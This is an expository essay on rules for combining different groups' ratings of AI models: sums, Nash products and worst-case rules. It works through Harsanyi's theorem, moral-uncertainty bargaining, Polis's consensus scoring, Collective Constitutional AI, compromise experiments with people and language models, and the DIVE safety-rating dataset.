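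Nash's solution avoids this because the disagreement point moves with the scale, and Kaneko and Nakamura's x0 has the same effect. An evaluator who thinks groups' ratings share neither a unit nor a zero therefore has to find a reference state or compare the groups' gains directly. Blackorby and Bossert consider such comparisons the most promising way around Arrow's theorem.

### Harsanyi's case for the average

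The strongest argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries and the social ranking both follow expected utility, and that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking treats them as equal. These assumptions imply that social welfare is a weighted sum of people's utilities.

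By the last assumption, welfare W depends only on the list of utilities. Since the social ranking uses expected utility, the welfare of a lottery is the average welfare of its outcomes. A lottery with probability t of outcome u and 1 − t of outcome v therefore satisfies

W(tu + (1 − t)v) = tW(u) + (1 − t)W(v).

Only a linear function plus a constant has this property, so W = w_1u_1 + … + w_nu_n + c.

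The Nash product violates Harsanyi's assumption about the social ranking. The outcomes (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) both have a product of 0.1, but a coin toss between them gives expected utilities of (0.55, 0.55) and a product of about 0.30, so the toss ranks above both outcomes it can lead to. Someone who agrees with Nash that a coin toss can be a fair bargain may accept this ranking and reject Harsanyi's assumption.

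Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the weights unspecified. In the running example, a weighted sum favours X over Y until group B's weight is about 15% higher than A's. To justify equal weights, an evaluator has to argue that a hundredth of a point is worth as much to B as to A. Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in one another's place, and that an impartial judge would choose as if equally likely to be anyone. Evaluators who multiply group averages also make such comparisons, because averaging within a group treats its members' ratings as comparable.

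Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify using average utility as the goal when training language models on people's choices. They show that the standard training method can miss that goal. In one version of their example, an answer gives 70% of users a utility of 1 and the other 30% a utility of −10, while an alternative gives everyone 0. The answer's average utility is −2.3, but the standard method ranks it above the alternative because users choose it 51% of the time.

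To put people's utilities in the same units, Aouad and colleagues assume that the random errors in people's choices are equally large for everyone. Someone who picks the preferred answer 73% of the time then has a utility difference of 1 between the answers, and someone who picks it 95% of the time has a difference of about 3. But the second person may simply be more careful, in which case the assumption is false and their utilities can't be compared this way.

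### Ethical theories that cannot walk away

Like groups of raters, moral theories have no deal to reject when someone has to act without knowing which theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as bargainers. They give each theory a credence p_i, the probability that it is correct, and choose the option with the largest value of

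(u_1 − d_1)^p_1 × … × (u_n − d_n)^p_n.

This method needs no exchange rate between theories. Splitting a theory into two identical copies and dividing its credence between them does not change the result. Similarly, if group A is split into two groups and each half gets half of A's exponent, Y still wins.

The method needs a disagreement point, but there is no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates for this point.

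One is the worst available result under each theory. They describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who divides his credence between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The table uses their utilities, assumes equal credences, and shows the Nash products with and without a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals.

| Proposal | All animals | Humans only | Product without rat study | Product with rat study |
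|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0 | **600** |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | **45** | 585 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

The rat study is never a serious option, but it lowers the starting point for the first theory from 10 to −50 and changes the winner from disease eradication to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest considering only Pareto-optimal options, which fixes this case but doesn't give an evaluator a stable ranking. With X, Y and Z on the list, only Y has a positive product. If X is withdrawn, Y and Z both have a product of zero, because each is now the worst remaining model for one of the groups.

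Another candidate is a lottery that picks a theory with probability equal to its credence, then takes that theory's best option. The lottery is undefined if a theory has options tied for best, unless the other theories are also indifferent between them. With two equally weighted groups of raters, it would choose X or Z with equal probability, giving the groups expected scores of 0.785 and 0.535. Y is better than the lottery for both groups. Without Y, neither X nor Z would beat it for both groups, so the product couldn't rank them.

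The last candidate is a fixed outcome, such as doing nothing or, for an evaluator, perhaps using a baseline model. A fixed outcome doesn't change with the list, but it can give an unlikely theory too much influence. Suppose a theory with 99% credence assigns 1 to option a, 0 to option b and −1,000 to doing nothing, while a theory with 1% credence assigns them 0, 1 and −1. The rule picks b because moving from b to a would increase the first theory's gain by only 0.1% but halve the second's. Similarly, the groups of users who most need some model to exist could have the least influence on which one is chosen.

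Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a different disagreement point for charitable donations. The money is divided among moral theories in proportion to their credence, and each share goes to the charity that is best under that theory. In one example, half the money would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception, which cancel each other out, so the result is worth 0 under both theories. Giving everything to malaria prevention is worth 3 under both, so it has the higher Nash product. This disagreement point works for a divisible budget, but a single finished model can't be divided among groups that way.

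A similar difficulty arises when parties can't communicate. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies whether civilisations too far apart to affect one another could still cooperate by reasoning alike. They never bargain, so it is unclear what counts as the outcome without a compromise. Treutlein considers two options, one where each civilisation pursues its own goals and one where each chooses its most advantageous threat. Under the second, the final compromise can be worse than if they had never cooperated.

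In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the Nash approach was worse than at least one version of maximising expected value across theories. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open. One of their objections to the Nash approach is that its result can depend on whether someone makes several decisions separately or together.

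The same thing can happen with models. Suppose model P scores (1.00, 0.10) with groups A and B on one task and (0.10, 1.00) on another, while model Q scores (0.30, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.30). Q has the larger product on each task, 0.105 against 0.100. But averaged over both tasks, P scores 0.55 with each group and Q only 0.325, so P has the larger product. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them avoids this conflict, because the total is the same whether one adds across groups or across tasks first.

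## Multiplying agreement across opinion groups in Polis

Polis is an open-source website where people write short statements about an issue and vote on one another's. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) reports that organisers had used it in thousands of conversations since development began in 2012. The software sorts participants into groups by how they voted, then scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. That score is a Nash product, although the software creates the groups rather than starting with existing ones.

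### How Polis forms its groups

Participants can agree, disagree or pass on a statement, but they can't reply to it. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the software turns these votes into groups. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, so each participant has a row of numbers. Most people see only some of the statements, and the software fills each gap with that statement's average vote. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the two directions in which the rows vary most, and places each participant on a flat map using those directions.

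The k-means algorithm divides the map into clusters of nearby participants. The software tries two to five clusters and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how close participants are to their own cluster compared with other clusters.

In 2015 organisers in Taiwan used Polis to consult the public about Uber. After moderation, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained, and the participants fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against it. The groups disagreed about whether Uber already faced enough regulation, but both wanted its drivers to have liability insurance. The two directions of the map accounted for 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes, so the groups reflected little more than a quarter of it. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one right way to find groups and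 that k-means can detect only simple patterns.

### Scoring a statement

For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a randomly chosen member would agree with the statement:

p = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2).

Passes count as votes, so a group that is unsure about a statement lowers the statement's score as much as a group that rejects it. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to 1/2 when nobody in the group has voted and pull it toward 1/2 when few people have. The statement's score is the product of p over all the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents this as a safeguard against the tyranny of the majority.

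Suppose three groups vote on statements G and H.

| Group | Agree with G | p for G | Agree with H | p for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 89 of 98 | 0.90 | 74 of 98 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 39 of 48 | 0.80 | 36 of 48 | 0.74 |
| Small | 1 of 8 | 0.20 | 6 of 8 | 0.70 |
| All voters | 84% | | 75% | |
| Product | | 0.14 | | **0.39** |

G has more support overall, but H scores more than twice as high. The small group cast only 5% of the votes, but its opposition is enough to keep G's score low. Even unanimous support in the other two groups would raise G's score only to 0.19.

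The product is the estimated chance that people picked at random, one from each group, would all agree with a comment. That is a better reason for multiplying than scale invariance, which matters little when every group's score is already a share of people. This interpretation does assume that each group should have one representative, whatever its size.

Zero is harder to defend as a disagreement point. A group scores zero when none of its members support a statement, but if the statement fails, the group goes without it, and members who oppose it prefer that outcome. A group that is 40% in favour and 60% against might well refuse the statement in a negotiation, yet Polis still counts it as a gain of about 0.4 for that group.

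### What the added counts do to a zero

Without the added counts, a statement that nobody in one group supported would score zero, however popular it was in the other groups. With them, the lowest possible p for a group that casts n votes is 1/(n + 2). This is 0.10 for the small group and 0.01 for the large one, so unanimous rejection by the large group reduces the score ten times as much as unanimous rejection by the small group.

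If a share q of the group's n votes are agreements, the estimate can be written as

p = (n / (n + 2)) × (q + 1/n).

When the group casts the same number of votes on every statement, the first factor is constant and doesn't affect the ranking. The added counts then have the same effect as lowering the group's zero by 1/n, which is 0.125 for the small group and about 0.01 for the large one. As with Kaneko and Nakamura's reference state, a lower zero gives a group less influence.

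The added counts can reverse a ranking. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who each agree only with their own party, except that one Republican and one Democrat agree on a few issues. A statement that only those two support gets 1% from each party. The worst-case rule ranks it above a statement that one whole party supports and the other unanimously rejects. So does the product of the raw shares, which is 0.0001 for the two-person statement and 0 for the one-party statement. With the added counts, the products become 0.0004 and 0.0097, so the one-party statement ranks higher. Revel and Pénigaud think it is plainly wrong to call the two-person statement representative, and Polis's formula avoids that mistake in this case.

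Both the product and the minimum can still favor a statement that most people in each group don't support. In another of their examples, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support a second. The second has the higher minimum and the higher product. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored Polis statements by the lower of two groups' agreement rates, and the results closely tracked the product. With two groups, then, the choice between these rules may matter less than whether a statement also has to reach some minimum level of support.

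### Choosing principles for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude partly on a constitution, a written list of principles that a model uses to judge which of two responses is better. Anthropic's employees wrote the original list. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to draft another with members of the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the process.

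They recruited 1,002 adults to represent the US population by age, gender, income and geography, and admitted only people with some familiarity with generative AI. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or incomprehensible statements, which left 275.

Polis found two opinion groups. The statements' scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues had no natural cutoff, so they worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the threshold at 0.723. After they merged similar statements, the public constitution had 75 principles.

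Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives examples of statements that were left out. Some, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", had little support overall. Two others, both from the organisers' starting list, failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

The threshold was much stricter than majority support, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose would govern. For the product of two probabilities to reach 0.723, each must be at least 0.723, or about 0.85 if they are equal. A statement with 80% support in each group would score 0.64 and fail.

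The support needed to pass the threshold also depends on the number of groups. If Polis had found a third group, a statement with 85% support in all three would have scored 0.61 and failed. Taking the nth root avoids this, because the geometric mean would be 0.85 with either two or three groups.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. We can't tell from these results whether multiplying helped, because the team didn't train a model on the statements with the highest overall support. Those statements might have been similar to the ones chosen by multiplying. For the median statement, the shares of participants who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart, so there were probably few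 conflicts for the rule to settle.

The process also left out trading, which is much of what happens in a bargain. Bill and Jack each gave up things they valued less for things they valued more. Polis scores each statement separately, so one group can't accept a principle it mildly dislikes in return for one it cares about. The votes don't record how much anyone cares, although Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark statements as important to them.

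Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, objects to calling the result a consensus, because it is a pattern in the votes of people who may never have discussed anything. Connor describes a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one experiment. Its leader saw no substantive connection between the statements that Polis had identified as consensus, and thought that real consensus required people to talk in person.

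### Splitting and merging groups

Polis applies Nash's symmetry condition to groups, so a group of 8 people and a group of 98 each contribute one factor to the product. Scores therefore depend on how the algorithm divides participants into groups, and the Computational Democracy Project warns that they can vary significantly with that choice.

With models X, Y and Z, splitting group A into two identical halves changed the product's winner from Y to X, because the product then counted A twice. The table also shows the results under the other two rules and for splitting group B instead.

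| Groups | Unweighted average | Nash product | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | X | Y | Z |
| A split in two | X | X | Z |
| B split in two | Y | Y | Z |
| B split in four | Y | Z | Z |

Splitting B in two also changes the unweighted average's winner from X to Y. The worst-case rule always picks Z, because repeating a score doesn't change the lowest score.

But real groups rarely split into identical parts. Suppose group B's score of 0.62 for model Z is the average of 0.74 in one half and 0.50 in the other, while both halves score Y at 0.58. If the evaluator treats the halves as separate groups, Z's lowest score falls to 0.50, and the worst-case rule picks Y.

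Drawing groups from the votes also undermines independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the product satisfies only if the groups stay fixed. Suppose X and Y are Polis statements instead of models, and their scores are rates of agreement. New statements on another topic could lead the algorithm to split group A in two. X would then overtake Y even though nobody had changed their vote on either.

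Merging has the opposite effect from splitting. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues) studies people who bargain as members of groups, such as political parties in a parliament. Suppose nine people in one group and one person outside it have 18 units to share, and get nothing if they disagree. The ordinary Nash product over all ten people gives each of them 1.8. A version that treats the groups symmetrically raises each person's gain to the power of 1 divided by the size of their group before multiplying. It splits the units equally between the two sides, so the nine people get 1 each and the other person gets 9.

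Both versions satisfy Pareto optimality, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They differ in whether symmetry applies to people or to groups, and Nash's conditions don't specify which.

Treating groups symmetrically can leave people worse off for joining one. If three people bargain separately over a divisible good, each gets a third. If two of them bargain as a group, the group gets half, so each member gets a quarter. Bergantiños and colleagues consider this less of a problem when people can't leave their groups. Polis participants don't choose a group directly, but their votes determine where the algorithm puts them. A faction that voted as a bloc could perhaps become a separate group and gain its own factor in the product.

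### Weighting groups by size

An evaluator can reduce the effect of splitting by giving each group an exponent equal to its share of the people, much as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt gave each moral theory an exponent equal to its credence. Splitting A into identical halves then doesn't change the product, because each half gets half of A's exponent.

The repair is incomplete when the halves differ. If B's score of 0.62 for Z comes from halves that score it 0.74 and 0.50, splitting B replaces 0.62 with their geometric mean, 0.61. A size-weighted average stays the same however the evaluator divides people into groups, because it is the average over everyone.

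Size weights also take away most of a minority's power to block. If each group's exponent is proportional to its number of votes, the weighted product is 0.80 for statement G and 0.74 for statement H, so G now wins. Even if nobody in the small group agreed with G, it would score 0.77 and still win. In the three-model example, X overtakes Y once group A has about 60% of the users, compared with about 46% under a size-weighted average, so the weighted product protects group B somewhat longer.

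Weights can also fall between these extremes. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, use several axioms, including consistency and monotonicity, to derive a family of rules in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to c^α. Here c is the number of members, and α is a constant, zero or greater, that the axioms don't determine. Setting α to 0 gives all groups equal power, and setting it to 1 makes power proportional to membership.

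If these powers are the exponents, splitting a group of c people in half changes its total power from c^α to 2(c/2)^α, which is 2^(1−α) times as much. The total doubles when α is 0, rises by 41% when α is 1/2 and stays the same when α is 1. The small group keeps H ahead of G until α reaches about 0.68. So any α below 1 that gives a small group extra protection also rewards splitting a group.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) addresses the same choice for demographic groups. It ranks responses by the worst-case rule but also proposes a more flexible measure that can weight each group by the square root of its size. It leaves open which measure to use, since the right one may depend on the situation.

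## What people choose when the sum and the product disagree

Nash's axioms are one way to choose between the sum and the product. Another is to ask people which outcome they prefer when the two rules disagree. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people about health care choices in *Intuitions of Compromise*, and most participants preferred the outcome with the higher product.

### Three groups and three proposals

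Participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on a project. Each of three proposals would benefit three groups of 33 people by different amounts. Depending on the scenario, the benefit was a shorter wait for an appointment, a shorter journey, a cheaper visit or extra years of life. Participants picked the proposal they thought was the best compromise.

In one scenario, the proposals cut the average cost of a visit by the following amounts.

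| Proposal | Savings in dollars | Sum | Product | Product of gains over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 | 0 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | **203** | 10,201 | 0 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | **132,651** | **125,000** |

Under proposal three, the first group saves $50 more than under proposal two and the other two groups each save $50 less, so the sum falls. The product rises because the first group's saving becomes 51 times as large, while the other two savings only halve.

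This scenario belongs to a "focused" set, in which every benefit is 1, 51 or 101. A "random" set uses whole numbers from 1 to 101. Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts. A bar chart showed each proposal's sum as total area, and a three-dimensional chart showed its product as the volume of a box.

Moore and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Only a fifth of those who took a chart-reading test passed and could take part. The study had four conditions with 102 participants in each, and everyone judged four scenarios.

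### What the participants chose

These are the results for the focused scenarios. The last column covers scenarios in which the sum and the product pick the same proposal.

| Charts shown | Chose product's winner | Chose sum's winner | Chose the other proposal | Chose shared winner when rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
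| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |

Random guessing would give 33% in every column. The product scored above that in all four conditions, and the sum scored below it. The charts don't seem to have pushed people toward the rule they illustrated, since support for the product was highest among people who saw only the area chart. People showed the same preference for the product in the random scenarios.

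People did worse at the task without the charts, and only 42% chose the proposal that was best by both rules. More people chose the proposal with the highest product when the rules disagreed, perhaps because equal benefits are easy to spot in a list of numbers.

### Other rules that fit the answers

Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality:

(1 − α) × (sum of benefits) − α × (average gap between groups).

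The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. They tried values in steps of 0.1 on the focused scenarios. Wherever this rule and the product disagreed, more people sided with the product. But at α = 0.2 and α = 0.3 the two rules never disagreed, so the answers support a moderate inequality penalty just as much as they support the product.

The focused scenarios can't distinguish the product from the worst-case rule either. A proposal that gives every group at least 51 has a product of at least 132,651, while one that leaves any group at 1 has a product of at most 10,201. The proposal with the highest product therefore always has the highest minimum, or ties for it. Only the random scenarios could distinguish the two rules. Moore and colleagues report a strong preference for the product there too, but they show the shares only in a chart.

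Choosing proposal three over proposal two is also consistent with maximising any power mean with an exponent below about 0.53, including the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum.

Making the worst-off group's benefit less extreme would narrow the range. Suppose proposal two gave (x, 101, 101) instead of (1, 101, 101). It would have a higher sum than (51, 51, 51) for any positive x and a higher product from x = 14 upward, but the worst-case rule would favor it only if x were above 51. Someone who still chose equal benefits at x = 30 would be rejecting the product.

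Other research suggests that some people would choose a more equal division than the one that maximises the product. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, draw on an earlier experiment in which people divided indivisible goods and often tried to minimise inequality. In one of their illustrations, two people can each get a utility of 35 if they throw one good away. The worst-case rule would give them 45 and 65, while both the sum and the product would give them 80 and 40.

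### Adding benefits that shrink

A utilitarian could accept most of these results. The sum in the experiment adds dollars, days, minutes or years, but utilitarians add up how much those things are worth to people. If the first $51 saved matters more than the next $50, equal savings can have the larger total value.

For example, suppose a saving's value is its square root. Proposal two is then worth 1 + 10.05 + 10.05 = 21.1 in total, and proposal three is worth slightly more, at 3 × 7.14 = 21.4. If the value is the logarithm of the saving, adding values ranks the proposals exactly as multiplying dollars does. The participants may therefore have been adding values, with each extra dollar counting for less as the saving grows, or multiplying dollars, or doing neither. Moore and colleagues don't think the participants multiplied in their heads, and leave open how the participants reached their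 answers.

An evaluator who thinks an extra point matters more to a badly served group can likewise defend multiplying scores without any appeal to bargaining.

### How often the rules disagree

The sum and the product picked different winners in 162 of 19,657 focused scenarios (0.8%), and in about 17% of the random set. The focused rate is low partly because benefits in those scenarios could only be 1, 51 or 101. With these values, apart from ties, the rules rank two proposals in opposite orders only when one gives two groups 101 and the third 1, and the other gives all three groups 51.

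Moore and colleagues also looked for disagreements in three existing datasets:

- Value Kaleidoscope, which lists values for and against actions in everyday dilemmas: 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or 1.5%.
- NLPositionality, in which demographic groups rate the acceptability of behaviour: 3 of 291, or 1.0%.
- Moral Machine, a survey about whom a driverless car should save: 89 of 12,600, or 0.7%.

They call these ballpark figures, because the rates vary a lot with the shape of the numbers. Still, the figures suggest that the choice of rule often doesn't change the winner. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used the sum, the product and the minimum to select statements meant to win agreement within a group. People's ratings of the selected statements showed few detectable differences between the rules.

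The average and the product disagree more when groups' scores are far apart. Suppose model X scores 0.95 with group A and 0.45 with group B, and a small change would lower A's score and raise B's. The average favours the change only if B gains more than A loses, but the product favours it if B gains more than 47% of what A loses. The two rules therefore disagree when B's gain is between 47% and 100% of A's loss. If the scores were 0.90 and 0.85, the range would be only 94% to 100%, so the rules would disagree about few changes. An evaluator whose groups all get similar scores can probably use either rule, but the choice matters when one group is badly served, which is the problem the product is meant to address.

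### Measuring from zero or from one

Moore and colleagues give two accounts of the disagreement point. In one note, they write that the product is degenerate for utilities below 1, so they use only utilities of 1 or more, and the disagreement point is also 1. In another, they write that they measure gains from zero. Their formula agrees with the second note, since it multiplies the benefits without subtracting anything.

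Setting the benefit without a deal to 0 also fits the story better, because nobody saves any money if the health department adopts no proposal. Utilities between 0 and 1 don't cause a problem, because switching from dollars to cents would make them larger without changing the ranking.

In the example, measuring gains from a starting point of 1 keeps proposal three in first place, but proposals one and two now tie with a product of zero because each leaves some group at that starting point. Across the focused scenarios, measuring gains this way turns some differences into ties but never reverses the order of two proposals.

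The random scenarios can change more when the starting point moves. Suppose one option gives three groups benefits of (2, 100, 100) and another gives them (20, 30, 30). Measured from zero, the first option has the larger product, 20,000 against 18,000. Measured from 1, the second does, 15,979 against 9,801. If a group's benefit is close to the starting point, a shift of a single dollar, day or year can decide which answer counts as support for the product.

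### What language models choose

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models. In the focused disagreements, GPT-4, the most capable OpenAI model they tested, picked the option with the highest product 83% to 93% of the time, depending on the condition, and never picked the one with the highest sum. But when the same option had both the highest sum and the highest product, GPT-4 chose it only 40% to 65% of the time. A model that consistently maximized the product would have chosen it every time. *Perceptions of Compromise* (Moore, Levine and Choi, 2024), a short version of the study, concluded that people and capable models both prefer the product, while the full paper puts more emphasis on how people and models differ.

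Results from later tests with other tasks are less consistent. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), four models recommended items to groups without being told how to combine the members' ratings. Three models' recommendations resembled those produced by adding the ratings, while Gemma 3 came closest to favouring whatever some member liked most. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), models that allocated resources gave more weight to total returns and less to fairness when they had to answer briefly.

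The format of the question also matters. Hosseini and Khanna found that models rarely produced equal allocations when they had to construct them, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently favoured equal outcomes when they could pick from a menu. Moore and colleagues used a menu of three proposals, so their results may not predict how a model would write a compromise from scratch.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) matched models to 150 people who had judged whether their own share of some goods was acceptable. The models in the main comparison agreed with their human counterparts on 55% to 67% of judgments. The small model Phi-4 came closest, ahead of the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra at 61%, which suggests that more capable models won't necessarily share people's sense of fairness. Because the judgments concern a person's own share, they don't show which rule a model would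 use on behalf of several groups.

### Estimating the exponent from choices

Researchers can estimate which power mean best fits someone's choices, instead of testing the product against one rival at a time. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* that one can learn a policymaker's power mean from a manageable number of examples, even noisy ones. The examples can be ratings of past outcomes or choices between pairs of outcomes.

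In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) choose the pairs adaptively. Each answer rules out part of the remaining range of exponents, and the next pair splits what is left. With four language models, the search took at most ten questions on average. But in a disaster-relief scenario, searches that began at the sum ended near it, while those that began at the worst-case rule gave more egalitarian results. Becquey and colleagues suspect that the models stuck with the position that the first questions implied. If so, the estimated exponent partly reflects the choice of first questions rather than the models' preferences.

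Their method also can't detect a preference for the Nash product, because it measures losses and considers only exponents of 1 or more. There is a good reason for that limit, since minimising a product of losses favours inequality. The word error rates of 35% and 19% that Koenecke and colleagues found have a product of 0.0665, while two rates of 27% have a product of 0.0729, so the unequal system would rank higher. An evaluator who wants to multiply has to turn errors into accuracies first. The products are then 0.527 for the unequal system and 0.533 for the equal one, so the equal system ranks higher.

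### Contractualism

Moore and colleagues call the sum utilitarian and the product contractualist. Contractualism is the view that moral principles depend on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. The product fits this view because Nash derived it as the agreement two rational bargainers would reach.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should approximate such agreements. Their suggested ideal is the action with the largest Nash product of gains over what each person would get without cooperating. Computing it is usually too hard, so the system chooses a method, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation. It picks the method with the largest expected value of

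(product of the gains it leads to) − (cost of using it).

Subtracting a cost from the Nash product removes its scale invariance. Suppose a simple rule leads to a product of 4 at no cost, and a simulated negotiation leads to 5 at a cost of 2. The rule wins by 4 to 3. Measuring one person's utilities in units a tenth the size multiplies both products by 10, and the negotiation then wins by 48 to 40. The system therefore needs a common scale for people's gains and its own costs, which Nash's axioms were designed to avoid.

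Levine and colleagues tested the general approach on 240 cases, half of them easy and half hard. In one, an AI agent had to decide whether to open a collaborator's protected file without asking. Prompting models to simulate a negotiation gave nearly perfect accuracy but used the most computation, while following rules used little computation but often failed in the hard cases. The researchers set the correct answers themselves, using their contractualist ideal. The cases also involve a conflict between mutual benefit and obeying a rule, so they don't show whether a product measures mutual benefit better than a sum.

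Contractualism doesn't require the product. Levine and colleagues mention other formal versions of it, including Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) puts people's preferences on a common scale and uses the worst-case rule to define a compromise.

### Whether intuitions can justify a rule

Philosophers often test principles against judgments about particular cases, and revise one or the other when they conflict. On this view, the experiment is legitimate evidence. Moore and colleagues drew their cases at random and asked many people, which improves on the usual practice of an author picking a striking case and reporting a personal intuition. People's judgments also matter politically, because a public body or an AI developer that has to impose a trade-off between groups has a reason to prefer one that the public finds fair.

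The opposing view is that popular intuitions can be mistaken, or can be answers to a different question. Participants were asked for the best compromise, and the word "compromise" may have led them to favour proposals that give everybody something. They might have cared more about the total if they had been asked which proposal the department should adopt. Moore and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which participants preferred the largest total to the best outcome for the worst-off. Popular intuitions also don't show which of Harsanyi's assumptions is wrong.

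People may also choose for others in ways that don't satisfy those others best. In experiments on television for groups, Masthoff found that people choosing programmes for others tended to average the ratings or protect the least happy viewer, but that multiplying the ratings was the most successful way to satisfy everyone.

The answers in the health-care experiment are good evidence against adding raw benefits when one group would get almost nothing. They are much weaker evidence for the product in particular, since several other rules predict the same choices. They also aren't an agreement between the groups, because the participants were observers with nothing to lose under any proposal. A group that would give up half its benefit might judge the compromise differently.

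## Safety ratings from different demographic groups

The participants in the health-care experiment judged benefits to other people. Safety raters often report how harmful they themselves find a system's output, so their ratings are closer to what a bargainer would bring to a negotiation. *Whose View of Safety?* introduced DIVE, a dataset containing such ratings from 30 demographic groups.

### The three rules on real scores

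The DIVE team, mostly at Google DeepMind, selected 1,000 images made by text-to-image models, each with its prompt. Participants in an earlier challenge had submitted them as unsafe, and the team prioritized images that trained safety raters had disagreed about. It then recruited 23 to 25 people in the United States and Britain for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. After the team removed careless raters, 637 people remained. Each rated about 50 images from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

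As with word error rates, the scale has to be reversed before multiplying. If a group's mean rating is h, its score can be 1 − h/4. The mean rating for harm to self was 1.20 for Black raters, 1.04 for South Asian, 0.91 for East Asian, 0.90 for Latinx and 0.77 for White raters. Grouping the same ratings by one trait at a time gives these results.

| Grouping | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
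|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.759 | 0.758 | 0.700 (Black) |
| Gender | 0.759 | 0.758 | 0.730 (women) |
| Age | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.758 (Gen Z) |

The average and the geometric mean are almost equal no matter how one groups the raters. The lowest score depends heavily on the grouping, and grouping raters by age completely hides the gap between ethnic groups.

There is only one model here, so there is nothing to rank. But if a small change helped Black raters and hurt White raters, the product would rise while the average fell only if the gain was between 87% (0.70/0.8075) and 100% of the loss.

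Average ratings over 1,000 images can also hide disagreement about particular images. The DIVE team repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and checked which images each sample would flag as unsafe. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would probably have passed.

### Agreement within groups

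Giving each group one factor in a product makes the most sense if its members want similar things. The group association index, from *GRASP* (2023), tests this by dividing the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. Both agreement scores are 0 when people agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. An index above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. Some of the DIVE results follow.

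| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Gen Z | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| White women | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| All women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Latinx, Gen X | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

Of the 31 groups defined by two traits, only Black Gen Z raters and Black Millennial raters had a statistically significant index after correction for multiple tests. Narrower groups aren't always more cohesive, since Latinx raters aged 44 and over agreed with outsiders slightly more than with one another. In D3, a dataset of offensive-language ratings, *GRASP* similarly found an index of 1.07 for people aged 18 to 30 but 0.85 for those aged 30 to 50.

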